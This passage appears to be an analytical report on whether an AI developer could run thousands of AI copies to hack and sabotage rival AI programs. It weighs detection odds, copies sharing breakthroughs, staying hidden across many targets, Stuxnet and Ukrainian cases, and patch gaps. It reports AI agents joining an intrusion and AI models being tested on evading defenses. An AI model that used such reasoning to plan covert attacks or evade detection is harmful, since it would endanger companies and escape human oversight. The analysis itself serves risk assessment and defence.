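If each failed attempt has a 5 percent chance of being detected and ending the attack, an attacker with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt gets in only 17 percent of the time, however many copies it has. An attacker with a 50 percent chance per attempt gets in 95 percent of the time. Detection therefore makes a better model more useful than more copies of a weak one, at least for steps the attacker can't practice elsewhere.

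A better model may not be any harder to detect, though. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared Astra with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's success rate at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities was 100 percent, compared with 85 percent for Sol. But on tasks that involved evading defenses, Astra scored 52 percent and Sol scored 51 percent. Astra also failed to break into any fully hardened target.

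Some researchers have begun adding AI defenders to simulated networks. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) found that without them, AI attackers succeeded 41 to 100 percent of the time, and that the choice of model mattered most. When Opus 4.6 defended one network of 15 computers, the attacker took over none of them. On another network, the defender tripled the time the attack took and cut the number of computers lost by 45 percent.

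### How many copies a developer could run

Arguments about large numbers of AI copies are older than AI that can hack well. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, estimated in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. He assumed that such a system would arrive around 2036 and need far more computing power to train than to run. He concluded that AI could overpower humanity through numbers, even if no copy was smarter than a person.

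Developers have publicly run far fewer copies on a single project. In late 2024, an Anthropic researcher started a thousand copies at once, each with its own simulated computer or website to hack, according to Postimees' *AI-teadlased arvutitest apokalüptilisi stsenaariume välja võlumas*, an Estonian translation of a Wall Street Journal article. More recent cases also involve around a thousand agents, although developers could run many more if they gave up other uses of their chips.

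AISI's median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, or about $11 an hour. At that rate, 1,000 copies working around the clock for 90 days would cost roughly $24 million, and 10,000 would cost roughly $236 million. Both are more than RAND's budget figure for a standard state operation but well within its $1 billion figure for a top-priority one. A hundred million copies would cost about $26 billion a day, so Karnofsky's numbers are still far from practical for a model used this way. A developer would pay less than this to run its own model, but it would lose the income from customers who could have used the same chips.

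### Copies that work together

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that every copy works alone. If copies can share what they find, the same number of them can achieve much more.

Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a 10 percent chance of success per try. A copy working alone completes all three about once in 1,000 attempts, so an attacker would need about 3,000 copies for a 95 percent chance of success. If the copies share each breakthrough, every copy can start the second step as soon as one has finished the first. The attacker then needs about 39 tries at each step, or 117 in all, for the same chance of success. The steps still have to happen in order, and a step that no copy can do stops the attack.

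AI agents have already worked together on this scale. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) reports that around 700 OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, running code on dozens of servers and gaining full control of one system.

Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one copy reports that an approach is hopeless and the others believe it, they may all give up on something that one of them could have done. The attack on HAWK could have been missed this way if the second copy had accepted the first one's conclusion.

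## Access, target knowledge and secrecy

In AISI's tests, the AI could reach the simulated network from the start, and nobody was trying to catch it. A real saboteur has to learn how a particular target works, gain access to it and stay hidden until the damage is done. Several scholars of cyber conflict think these requirements limit attacks more than a shortage of hackers or ideas does. Much of their evidence comes from Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges.

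### What Stuxnet took

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It targeted the plant at Natanz where Iran enriched uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin gas at very high speed. Lewis (2020) recounts that leaks later traced it to Olympic Games, an operation by US and Israeli intelligence agencies.

The control network at Natanz had no connection to the internet, so the attackers couldn't break in from abroad. They got in through contractors who worked at the plant and helped without knowing it, according to *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013).

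Programming may have been a small part of the cost. At $200 an hour, the earlier estimate of Stuxnet's engineering labor comes to $8 million to $12 million. In Lindsay and Kello's *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), the political scientist Jon Lindsay cites reports that the George W. Bush administration authorized $300 million for joint covert projects against Iran's nuclear program. That money may have paid for more than Stuxnet, but it didn't cover the staff, equipment and experience that the agencies already had.

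Rare exploits helped Stuxnet, but so did the defenders' neglect of simple precautions. Analysts usually count four zero-days in it. It also used publicly known flaws that Iran hadn't patched, and Lindsay notes that the Iranians were still relying on default passwords.

Slayton (2017) argues in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* that intelligence was the major expense of Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear centrifuges. To damage the centrifuges, the attackers had to know details such as how the Iranians controlled the pressure inside them. Engineers pass on much of what they know about running a plant in person and never write it down, so this information generally isn't on computers. Getting it takes spies on the ground, which is expensive and risky.

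The attackers also needed somewhere to test the worm. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had done this at its Dimona nuclear site, on centrifuges like Iran's. One reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that real equipment used in such tests may be pushed past its limits and have to be replaced.

Stuxnet took five years to develop, according to Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). A Belarusian antivirus company found it in June 2010, after it had spread, apparently by accident, far beyond the Natanz plant. It is usually estimated to have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those at the plant.

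Experts disagree about how long the attack delayed Iran. Slayton puts the delay at less than three months. In 2012, The New York Times reported that the Obama administration's internal estimate was 18 months to two years, and that some experts doubted it. Even the higher estimate is much shorter than the time the attack took to prepare.

The attackers might have done more damage if they hadn't needed to hide. They designed the worm to make enrichment less efficient rather than cause a sudden breakdown, which Lindsay takes as a sign that they feared getting caught.

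### What more programmers would have changed

Neither government has published a schedule for the operation, so the answers in this table are inferences from the public record.

| Part of the operation | Would more programmers have sped it up? |
|---|---|
| Writing the software | Yes, although the parts still had to fit together |
| Finding vulnerabilities | Yes |
| Learning how the plant worked | Partly, by studying stolen documents |
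| Getting centrifuges to test on | No |
| Reaching the isolated network | Very little, since someone had to carry the worm in |
| Wearing down the centrifuges | No, because the damage was gradual by design |

If programming took two to three of the five years and all other work stopped during that time, unlimited programmers would have saved two to three years. The operation would still have taken at least two. In practice, the programmers and the spies probably worked at the same time, so the saving would have been smaller.

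Slayton's analysis also partly supports the labor view, because she finds that skilled labor, not technology, made up most of both sides' costs. But the workers included nuclear engineers who understood enrichment, as well as hackers. An AI with expert engineering knowledge could do part of that work, but it couldn't recruit a contractor's employee in person or obtain a centrifuge.

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Lindsay concludes that cyberattack is harder and defense more feasible than people generally think, because code is difficult to turn into a weapon. He expects cyberattacks to slightly increase the power that strong states have over weak ones, not to let weak states overturn it.

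That is a lot to conclude from Stuxnet alone. In *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace* (2017), a review of Slayton's work, Valeriano calls the attack a likely outlier. *Stuxnet, revisited (again)* (2025) argues that this exceptional operation still shapes how people judge what cyberattacks can do. Lindsay's own view has changed, and the announcement of a talk he gave at the Hertie School describes Stuxnet as part of about two decades of secret campaigns. If so, the cost of the attack is hard to separate from the cost of the other operations.

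An AI developer attacking its rivals would also have advantages that the agencies behind Stuxnet lacked. It already owns data centers full of AI chips and employs people who know how to train models, so it wouldn't need to build a copy of an unfamiliar plant. Rivals that sell access to their models must connect some of their computers to the internet. The attacker also may not need to break any machinery. Slayton considers it fairly cheap and easy to break into information networks, but much harder to cause a particular physical effect. Long (2017) likewise argues that whether attack is easier than defense depends on the target.

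The developer would still have to learn how each rival arranges its systems, including where it keeps copies of its models and which machines are cut off from the network. An intruder could read some of this in emails and shared documents, probably more than at a centrifuge plant. But a rival may use chips that the developer doesn't have, and a secret government program could be as isolated as Natanz.

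### Speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, offers a more general explanation of why cyberattacks disappoint the people who order them. Unlike an army, a hacker usually can't keep fighting after being seen, because a victim who discovers the intrusion can delete the malicious software and fix the flaw. The hacker also has to work through a system that someone else designed and that may behave in unexpected ways.

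Maschmeyer judges operations by three qualities:

- Speed is how quickly an operation produces its effects, counted from the start of preparations.
- Intensity combines how severely the attack affects each target with how many targets it affects.
- Control is the attacker's power over the target's systems and over what the attack does to them.

All else equal, attackers who gain speed, effect or control tend to lose some of the other two. Attackers who hurry have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes. Those who want a bigger effect have to get into more systems, or more sensitive ones, and each additional intrusion is another chance for someone to notice. Those who want precise control need longer to prepare and may have to limit how far the attack spreads. Maschmeyer calls this the subversive trilemma and argues that an attacker can maximize at most two of the three.

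He tested the idea on five attacks against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017, using technical reports, leaked documents and interviews with Ukrainian experts. He attributes all five to hackers backed by Russia, and four to Sandworm, a group in Russian military intelligence.

| Attack | Preparation | Effect | What went wrong for the attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2–3 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours | Staff restored them from backups before election day |
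| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power for up to six hours | Workers switched to manual control |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv without power for 75 minutes | Commands went to the wrong addresses, and workers switched to manual control |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Data destroyed on about 500,000 computers in Ukraine | It spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
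| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets disrupted | The effects were small and temporary |

The hackers had to rush the first attack because Ukraine announced the election unexpectedly, and they overlooked the backups. For the 2015 blackout, they needed five months to get from the power companies' office computers to the control systems, then 14 more months to learn how to operate them. They spent another year on a tool that could, in theory, damage equipment in the grid. It failed because they missed a quirk in how the control systems handled network addresses.

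NotPetya was the only one of the five attacks to do measurable economic harm, reducing Ukraine's GDP by about 0.5 percent. The attackers hid it in an update to a popular Ukrainian accounting program, and from there it spread by itself. It also damaged Russian companies and led to US sanctions. For BadRabbit, the hackers reused much of NotPetya's code but made it spread only when someone clicked on a fake update. They kept control of it, and it achieved very little.

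Maschmeyer chose Ukraine because conditions there favored the attackers. Russia is a leading cyber power with spies inside Ukrainian institutions, and many Ukrainian plants used Russian technology. If the trade-off limited these attacks, it should also limit attacks on harder targets.

But the test is less demanding than it looks, because speed, intensity and control are difficult to measure and only an operation that did well on all three would have counted against the theory. None of the five cases shows what happens when an attacker improves speed alone. Also, the power companies recovered quickly because their workers could run old equipment by hand, and nobody can run a cluster of AI chips by hand.

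Russia may instead have held back on purpose, either to send a warning or to test its tools. Maschmeyer replies that observers can't agree on what the warning was or whom it was for. He also doubts that anyone would spend years on a tool and then reveal it merely as a test. Whatever Russia intended, the wrong addresses and the overlooked backups were mistakes.

### Whether AI labor relaxes the trade-off

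Maschmeyer's comparison assumes that the attackers' skill and resources stay the same. AI labor would increase both, and it looks able to solve some of the Russian hackers' problems. If AI copies had learned to operate the power companies' systems in two weeks instead of 14 months, preparations for the 2015 blackout would have taken less than six months instead of 19. One Ukrainian expert told Maschmeyer that the Sandworm hackers were "just people" who had made mistakes before. Extra AI copies could have checked for backups and tested the 2016 tool more thoroughly.

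But the hackers spent part of the 14 months learning by watching the power companies' own control systems, so they had to stay inside without being noticed.

A simple formula shows how time and the number of targets affect secrecy. Let h be the chance that a target discovers the intrusion in a given month, m the number of targets and t the number of months the attacker spends inside. If discoveries are independent, the chance that nobody notices is

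(1 − h)^(m × t)

With h at an invented 1 percent, the results are:

| Targets | Months inside | Chance that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 55% |
| 5 | 3 | 86% |
| 20 | 3 | 55% |
| 20 | 12 | 9% |

If AI labor cuts the time an attacker spends inside each target from 12 months to three, the attacker could hit the same five targets with much less risk of detection, or 20 targets at the old risk. That is a large improvement, but the attacker still has to choose between more targets and better secrecy.

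Even this improvement holds only if the risk of detection grows with time spent inside. If each action has its own chance of setting off an alarm, doing the same work in a quarter of the time is no safer, and the burst of activity may be easier to spot. Better models might leave fewer traces, but in Irregular's tests GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than an older model at evading defenses.

In 2021, Maschmeyer expected AI to give attackers more control over large operations, partly by helping them map networks. He thought it would also help defenders detect intruders, so he expected the trilemma to remain.

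### Why exploits don't make a cyber force

By 2022, more than 40 states had publicly set up military cyber commands and at least a dozen more were planning to, according to *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022). Yet only a few nations carry out the most significant operations, as the Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted when it hosted a discussion of Max Smeets's book *No Shortcuts*. This suggests that exploits are not the main obstacle, since any government with enough money could buy them.

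Smeets divides what a cyber command needs into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organization. He considers people the most important, and they include analysts, linguists and lawyers as well as hackers. Exploits and tools are useless without people who know how to use them, and an attacker who knows a target very well can often succeed with a publicly known flaw.

Organization determines whether those people can use one another's knowledge, but it can also do harm. American University's review of the book, *No Shortcuts*, explains that a command increases the risk of exposure if it blurs the line between military operations and spying. For example, a noisy act of sabotage might reveal access that spies had spent years building. *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017) also finds that organizational ability strongly affects whether attack or defense has the advantage.

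If people are the scarcest resource, AI copies could relieve the shortage. A leading developer wouldn't have to spend years recruiting and training hackers, and the same model could translate documents and analyze stolen data.

The developer would still have little experience of running secret operations. It would need to decide which intrusions deserve its best exploits, how sure it must be before striking, and who can call off the attack. Governments have learned some of this from real operations, which are often messier and less successful than the press coverage suggests, according to Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*. AI copies could rehearse on simulated networks, but they couldn't learn from this how a real rival would react. The developer's employees could also expose the plan.

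### Sabotage that stayed hidden

A sabotage tool called fast16 shows that an attack can stay hidden for much longer than Stuxnet did. SentinelLabs, the research arm of a security company, dates it to 2005. The tool spread across networks and secretly changed the results of high-precision engineering and physics software. Schneier (*Fast16 Malware*, 2026) writes that the errors could cause anything from faulty research to catastrophic damage to real equipment. A separate analysis of the code, Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's physics sabotage engine* (2026), also describes a function aimed at physics simulations.

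Schneier thinks that a state was almost certainly behind fast16, probably the United States, and that the target was Iran. The evidence for the target is circumstantial. SecurityWeek reports that SentinelLabs identified three engineering programs that fast16 may have been designed to corrupt, one of which Iran appears to have used in nuclear weapons research. SentinelLabs hadn't found the exact versions fast16 was built for. Nobody has shown publicly what damage it did, if any.

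SentinelLabs, quoted in Paganini's *Fast16*, calls the attack a "harbinger" of sabotage against extremely expensive computing work of national importance. Training a frontier AI model is also expensive, and a rival that didn't know its results were wrong might waste months on them. But the attacker would have to know the rival's software well. AI training can also tolerate small numerical errors that would ruin an engineering calculation, and larger errors would be easier to notice.

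This kind of attack gives up speed and certainty in exchange for secrecy. It might suit a government that wants to slow a competitor over several years. A developer that needed every rival to stop by a certain date would have trouble telling whether the attack was working.

### Stopping every rival at once

Stuxnet had one main target, but a developer trying to stop its rivals would have several, which lowers the odds of stopping them all, as in the earlier example of five rivals. If the attacker has the same chance s of stopping each of m targets, and the results are independent, the chance of stopping every target is sᵐ.

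| Chance at each target | 5 targets | 10 targets | 20 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

An attack that works nine times out of ten against a single company's AI program would have only a 35 percent chance of disabling the programs of all ten companies in a group of ten. If the attacker could tolerate one survivor, the chance of success would rise to 74 percent, but the survivor might be the program that the attacker most needed to stop.

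Someone who thinks labor is the main limit can reply that attackers can retry after a failure. If each attempt has a 90 percent chance of success and the attacker can make three independent attempts at each target, the chance of stopping any given target rises to 99.9 percent, and the chance of stopping all ten is 99 percent. Research on the targets is also labor that AI copies could share.

Repeated attempts work best for break-ins, because a failed attempt may go unnoticed and the attacker can look for another way in. They work less well for sabotage, because the victim then knows an attack is under way. If the attacker has a 99.9 percent chance of getting into each of ten rivals, but the sabotage works only 90 percent of the time, the chance of stopping all ten is about 35 percent. Practicing on copies of the rivals' systems could improve those odds, if the attacker has learned enough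 about the systems to copy them accurately.

The targets may not be independent, which could help the attacker. NotPetya reached hundreds of thousands of computers through one accounting program, and the SolarWinds hackers got into many organizations through one supplier. If ten rivals depended on the same vulnerable product, the attacker's chance of stopping them all might be close to the 90 percent chance of stopping one. But a single update to that product could shut the attacker out of all ten.

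Attacking rivals one after another would give the later ones time to prepare. Lindsay points out that after Stuxnet was discovered, security experts around the world analyzed it, and Iran got their advice and the software fixes for free. Ukraine's grid operator learned from the 2015 blackout and restored power much faster the following year.

Targets don't always act on warnings. Every power company affected by the 2015 blackout had found signs of the intrusion months earlier, and none of them responded. AI companies would probably pay more attention to news that someone was sabotaging their competitors, but they might also fail to act.

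An attacker who wants to strike all its rivals at once without warning must first get into every rival's systems and stay hidden until the last intrusion is ready. If each of ten rivals has a 5 percent chance of discovering the preparations, and a single discovery would warn the others and ruin the plan, the attacker has only a 60 percent chance of remaining undetected until the attack. More copies or a better model could raise that chance by shortening the preparations or making the intrusions harder to notice, but more reliable sabotage would not.

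## Defenders can add AI labor too

The rivals in this scenario are also AI developers, so they can use thousands of their own AI copies to search their software for flaws and watch for intruders. How much an attacker's AI labor achieves therefore depends on how much labor the defenders use. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that increases on both sides tend to help attackers at first and defenders later.

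### Why growth can favor attack, then defense

The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. People use the phrase for so many things, including cost, damage and difficulty, that *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful to ask which side the balance favors. Garfinkel and Dafoe ask a narrower question, which is how the attacker's expected success changes as both sides invest more while the ratio between their investments stays the same.

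One example is a country that builds a wall along its border. A wall along half the border does little good because the attacker can go around it. If both sides double their spending, the wall covers the whole border and becomes much more than twice as useful.

A search for vulnerabilities can work the same way. Suppose the defender's software contains N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender hasn't found it too, so the expected number of usable zero-days is

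A × (N − D) / N

Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the defender finds about one of the attacker's ten, leaving the attacker with nine. If each side finds 50, the attacker is left with 25, the most possible when both find the same number. If each finds 90, the attacker is left with nine again, and if both find all 100, it has none.

Nine flaws are still more than enough for an attacker who needs only one. Each side would have to find 99 of the 100 before the expected number fell below one. A defender that found and fixed all 100 would be safe from this kind of attack no matter how many hackers the attacker had. If the defender found only half, an attacker with enough labor to find every flaw would have 50 left to use.

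Garfinkel and Dafoe make three simplifying assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, nobody adds new flaws during the contest, and each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last until none remain. The third is unrealistic because rare flaws take far more searching to find than easy ones. They report that diminishing returns don't change the basic pattern, but the turn toward defense could still be a long way off.

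The defender benefits if both sides tend to find the same flaws. Two developers that ran the same model on the same code might find the same 50 flaws, which would leave the attacker with none instead of 25. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that automated tools might make the two sides' discoveries overlap more. However, a leader attacking its rivals would probably have the better model and could concentrate on flaws that the rivals' models miss.

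The turn toward defense also requires the defender to cover every route an attacker might take. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible in missile defense, because interceptors fired in huge numbers would get in each other's way. Their cyber model includes only undiscovered software flaws. It leaves out attacks that deceive people, and a company can't find and remove every way of fooling its employees.

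### When defenders find flaws but don't fix them

The model treats a flaw as useless to the attacker once the defender has found it. In practice, somebody first has to write a fix and install it. Let f be the share of the defender's discoveries that it has fixed by the day of the attack. If each side finds x of the N flaws, the attacker can expect to have

x × (1 − f × x / N)

usable flaws. With 100 flaws, the results are:

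| Flaws each side finds | Defender fixes all it finds | Defender fixes 80% | Defender fixes 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 25 | 19 | 20 | 24 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 45 |
| 75 | 19 | 30 | 64 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

The attacker's total peaks when x equals N / (2f). If the defender fixes no more than half the flaws it finds, the two sides run out of flaws to find before they pass that peak, so more searching by both sides always helps the attacker.

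Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive program, gives an idea of how low f can be for open-source software, where many projects have only a few maintainers, working in their spare time. On November 2, 2026, its public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine, so about 4 percent of the flaws maintainers knew about were marked fixed. VulnCheck, which called the numbers damning, counted 15 new fixes since early September.

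The real share is probably higher. Anthropic's dashboard for the same date lists 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws, or 12 percent, which is still far below half. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies in the program also fix flaws in their own products, and that these never appear in the ledger.

Human attention is the main bottleneck. By October 8, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and manually reviewed only about 6,000. It has since let maintainers request scans and check the results themselves, but people still have to do that checking.

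Maintainers acknowledge reports of flaws much faster than they fix them. The security company Tuskira analyzed roughly the first nine weeks of the program and found that maintainers took a median of about five hours to acknowledge a report, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). But Anthropic was finding about 25 verified flaws a day, while maintainers were recording only about 1.5 fixes a day. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

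Companies with paid staff can do much better, as Mozilla did when it fixed the Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview found. Techzine also reports that Claude Security, an Anthropic tool for businesses, helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

### Microsoft's flood of patches

Microsoft uses a system of more than 100 specialized AI agents to find flaws in its own products. The company's monthly update fixed 163 new flaws in April, 621 in July, 972 in September and 1,415 in October, according to ID.nl's *Patch Tuesday oktober 2026* (2026). Other counts for October differ by a few flaws, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026) reports that the month's total exceeded the total for all of 2025.

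Microsoft has therefore sped up both finding and fixing flaws, but each fix makes work for its customers, who have reason to test updates before installing them. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws* reports that Microsoft had to send out an emergency patch to repair what September's large release had broken. Microsoft is now trying out a system that groups flaws by the environments they affect, so that customers can decide which updates are urgent. Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025’s annual total* (2026) reports that the US government gave federal agencies three days to fix the only flaw in the October release that attackers were known to be using.

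Attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws. By mid-November, the number of vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, while the share that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 percent, according to VulnCheck figures reported by the French outlet Clubic. The rate was similar for flaws found by AI. In the first half of the year, attackers used 14 of the 1,061 that VulnCheck had traced, or 1.3 percent, according to *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026).

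If the total number of flaws doubled and the share exploited held steady, about twice as many flaws would be exploited. But VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) in August that the number of exploited flaws wasn't growing. His figures covered only the first half of the year, so both claims may be right.

The low share helps an ordinary company, which can fix the few flaws that criminals are using and leave the rest for later. An AI developer facing a determined attacker can't rely on that strategy, because the attacker may choose any flaw that works on the developer's systems, even one that nobody has used before.

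Attackers are also getting faster. Joos reports that for half of exploited flaws, the first confirmed attack now comes within 80 days of the flaw becoming public, down from 120 days a year earlier.

### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, showed how differently finding a flaw, fixing it and installing the fix can go.

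@IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026) reports that a developer working for the PHP Foundation, which oversees the language, noticed signs of the problem in 2024. Nobody knew how to exploit it then, so other repairs came first. On July 30, 2026, the security company Calif began an audit, and 12 days later it reported that an attacker could use the problem to run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. In ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, a security consultant says that an AI model helped Calif's researchers, but a person decided where to look.

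The fix took another ten weeks. AI tools helped check reports and reproduce attacks, while people judged how serious the reports were and chose the repairs. Choosing was hard because changes to such a central part of PHP could break existing programs. The security team had considered several solutions since 2024 without agreeing on one.

The foundation called the delay a "structural failure" and is changing its rules to allow decisions by majority vote. It was also short-staffed, with an executive director as its only full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026). Since July, the security team had dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

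The foundation planned to release the fix on October 22. It moved the release forward by a day after the flaws' registration numbers leaked on October 20, according to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). Half an hour after announcing the new date, the foundation had another problem, because Calif had accidentally published a video of its attack working. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* records that the first tool named after the flaws was scanning websites about eight hours later, ten hours before the fix came out. Chainguard, a security company that had received the fix in advance, then released repaired software more than six hours early, which let attackers study the fix.

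Defenders did some of the scanning to check for vulnerable machines. But someone may have known about the flaws before the leak. Lowenstein Sandler's *PHP2Shell* (2026) mentions records of an attempted attack on October 17, three days earlier.

Some organizations took much longer than others to install the fix. OVHcloud's *php2shell* reports that the hosting company protected more than 6 million websites on 5,000 servers, and wrote its own fixes for eight old versions of PHP that had no official one. Elsewhere, customers had to wait for their hosting providers. Tom's Hardware reports that nearly 73 percent of PHP installations were running unsupported versions. PHP was also built into firewalls, phone systems and other products whose owners might not have known it was there. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* gives estimates of two million to more than five million exposed machines. Some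 organizations, including London's Metropolitan Police, took their websites offline.

Three weeks later, there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, ITPro reports. Most of the break-ins involved firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet. Exploiting the flaws on real systems had proved harder than the demonstration suggested, although some break-ins may still come to light. The low total is good news for website owners in general, but an attacker trying to stop a few AI companies would need only a handful of break-ins, if they reached the right systems.

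### Which steps AI labor speeds up

AI labor speeds up finding vulnerabilities more than fixing them, because many copies can easily split up a search. Writing a fix is harder to divide. Copies can draft several fixes and test each one, but if every option would break somebody's program, people still have to agree on which to accept.

AI can also help with installation, for example by listing the machines that need a fix or adapting the fix to an old version. But it can't install an update that a supplier hasn't released, and some problems appear only after the new software has been running for a while. Help Net Security reports that companies commonly spend two to six weeks testing updates to ordinary software packages. Tuskira, which sells security products, estimates that three to five months pass between a private report and a working fix on a company's systems.

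AI can quickly turn a published flaw into an attack. Mythos Preview built working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows within hours, at about $2,000 each, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. If a company tests an update for two weeks before installing it, an attacker with such a model has nearly all of that time to use the flaw.

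### How an AI developer differs

A frontier AI developer can avoid much of this delay. It writes a lot of its own software, so its AI copies can search code that outsiders can't read, and it can install a repair without waiting for volunteers to agree. Even a rival with a tenth of the 7 million AI workers that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI would have 700,000. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a defender with fewer workers than the attacker can still succeed if it finds and fixes nearly every vulnerability.

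The quality of those workers could be a bigger problem. Weaker models couldn't exploit most of the browser flaws that Mythos Preview could, so a rival using a weaker model might not realize how dangerous some of its own flaws were. It could try to get access to a better model. CNA reports that Anthropic offers its Mythos models to vetted security teams. But a foreign rival might not qualify, and a leader planning an attack could refuse to give its targets access.

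AI developers also change their systems quickly, so the model's assumption that nobody adds new flaws doesn't hold. The average number of open flaws is the number added each month multiplied by the average number of months each one stays open. Suppose a company adds 20 exploitable flaws a month.

| Average time to find and fix a flaw | Flaws open at any moment |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 80 |
| Half a month | 10 |
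| 3 days | 2 |

The 20 is invented, but the proportions hold for any number. Faster repairs leave an attacker fewer flaws to exploit, though some will always be open while the company keeps writing new code. The set of open flaws also changes constantly, so one that an attacker had saved for months might no longer work on the day of the attack.

A developer can also reduce the amount of code that outsiders can reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic used Claude to look for unnecessary exposure in 25 open-source projects. After Anthropic shared its findings, the maintainers of OpenSSH, a widely used remote-access program, put about 20 percent of its code out of reach of users who hadn't logged in. Those users can no longer exploit any flaw in that code, including flaws nobody has found, which makes N smaller in Garfinkel and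 Dafoe's terms.

Defenders can also slow the attacker down. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models a series of defenses that an attacker must overcome before anyone detects the intrusion. In this model, small changes in the speed of detection relative to attack have the same effect as exponential changes in the number of attacks. Defenders can gain that advantage without working faster if they require human approval for risky actions, limit the speed of data transfers or lock accounts after failed logins. A one-day wait for approval adds a day to the attack whether the attacker has ten copies or ten thousand. It also delays the company's own work by a day, which a developer racing to build better models may not accept.

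A developer has the least control over software it buys. Its cloud services, office programs and network equipment may contain flaws that only the supplier can fix. If a firewall at an AI company had contained the vulnerable version of PHP, the company could have blocked access to the management page from the internet, but it would have had to wait for the manufacturer's update like any other customer.

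### What is known about security at AI companies

The incidents AI companies have disclosed show weaknesses in their suppliers and in their own systems. In November 2025, OpenAI said that hackers had taken names, email addresses and other details of some business users from Mixpanel, a company that analyzed traffic on one of its websites. The hackers didn't get into OpenAI's own systems. The Hugging Face intrusion, however, began in a test environment that OpenAI had wrongly believed was cut off from the outside world. An attacker could take advantage of the same kind of mistake.

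Companies publish much less about their defenses, and what they publish is mostly about preventing theft. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it described more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to model weights and limits on how much data could leave its systems. Anthropic designed these controls mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. A leading developer with thousands of AI hackers would have far more labor than most such attackers.

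The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had moved some of its technology to offline computers and begun blocking unapproved internet connections. Such measures could also make sabotage harder, because an intruder would have trouble reaching the offline machines or sending commands to malicious software inside the network.

Other protections against theft would do little to stop a saboteur. For example, the weights of a large model are so large that a limit on outgoing data could make stealing them take weeks, but an intruder who only wanted to delete them wouldn't need to send any data out.

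## How long a damaged AI program would stay down

How long a successful break-in delays a rival depends on what the attacker damages and how quickly the rival can replace it. Deleting a model's weights, for example, achieves very little if the company has another copy elsewhere.

An attacker can interrupt work, spoil it without anyone noticing, destroy data or destroy hardware. Interruptions are usually the quickest to fix. Hardware takes the longest to replace but is the hardest to destroy with software alone.

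| Part of the program | What digital damage could do | What would survive | What sets the time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Crash them or spoil the results | Progress up to the last good copy | Restarting and redoing lost work |
| Stored models | Delete or alter them | Copies offline, at other sites or already released | Copying them back, or retraining |
| Data and code | Delete or alter them | Backups, public sources, copies on staff computers | Checking backups and collecting unique data again |
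| Chips and facilities | Shut them down or, rarely, break them | Most of the hardware | Reinstalling software, or buying new equipment |
| Suppliers | Halt production or deliveries | Chips already installed | The supplier's own recovery |
| Staff knowledge | Delete documents and lock people out | What people remember | Hiring and training, if people leave |

### Interrupting a training run

Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, and one failed chip can stop all of them. Developers therefore save regular checkpoints, which are copies of the model and everything else they need to resume training. After a crash, they load the last checkpoint and redo the training that came after it.

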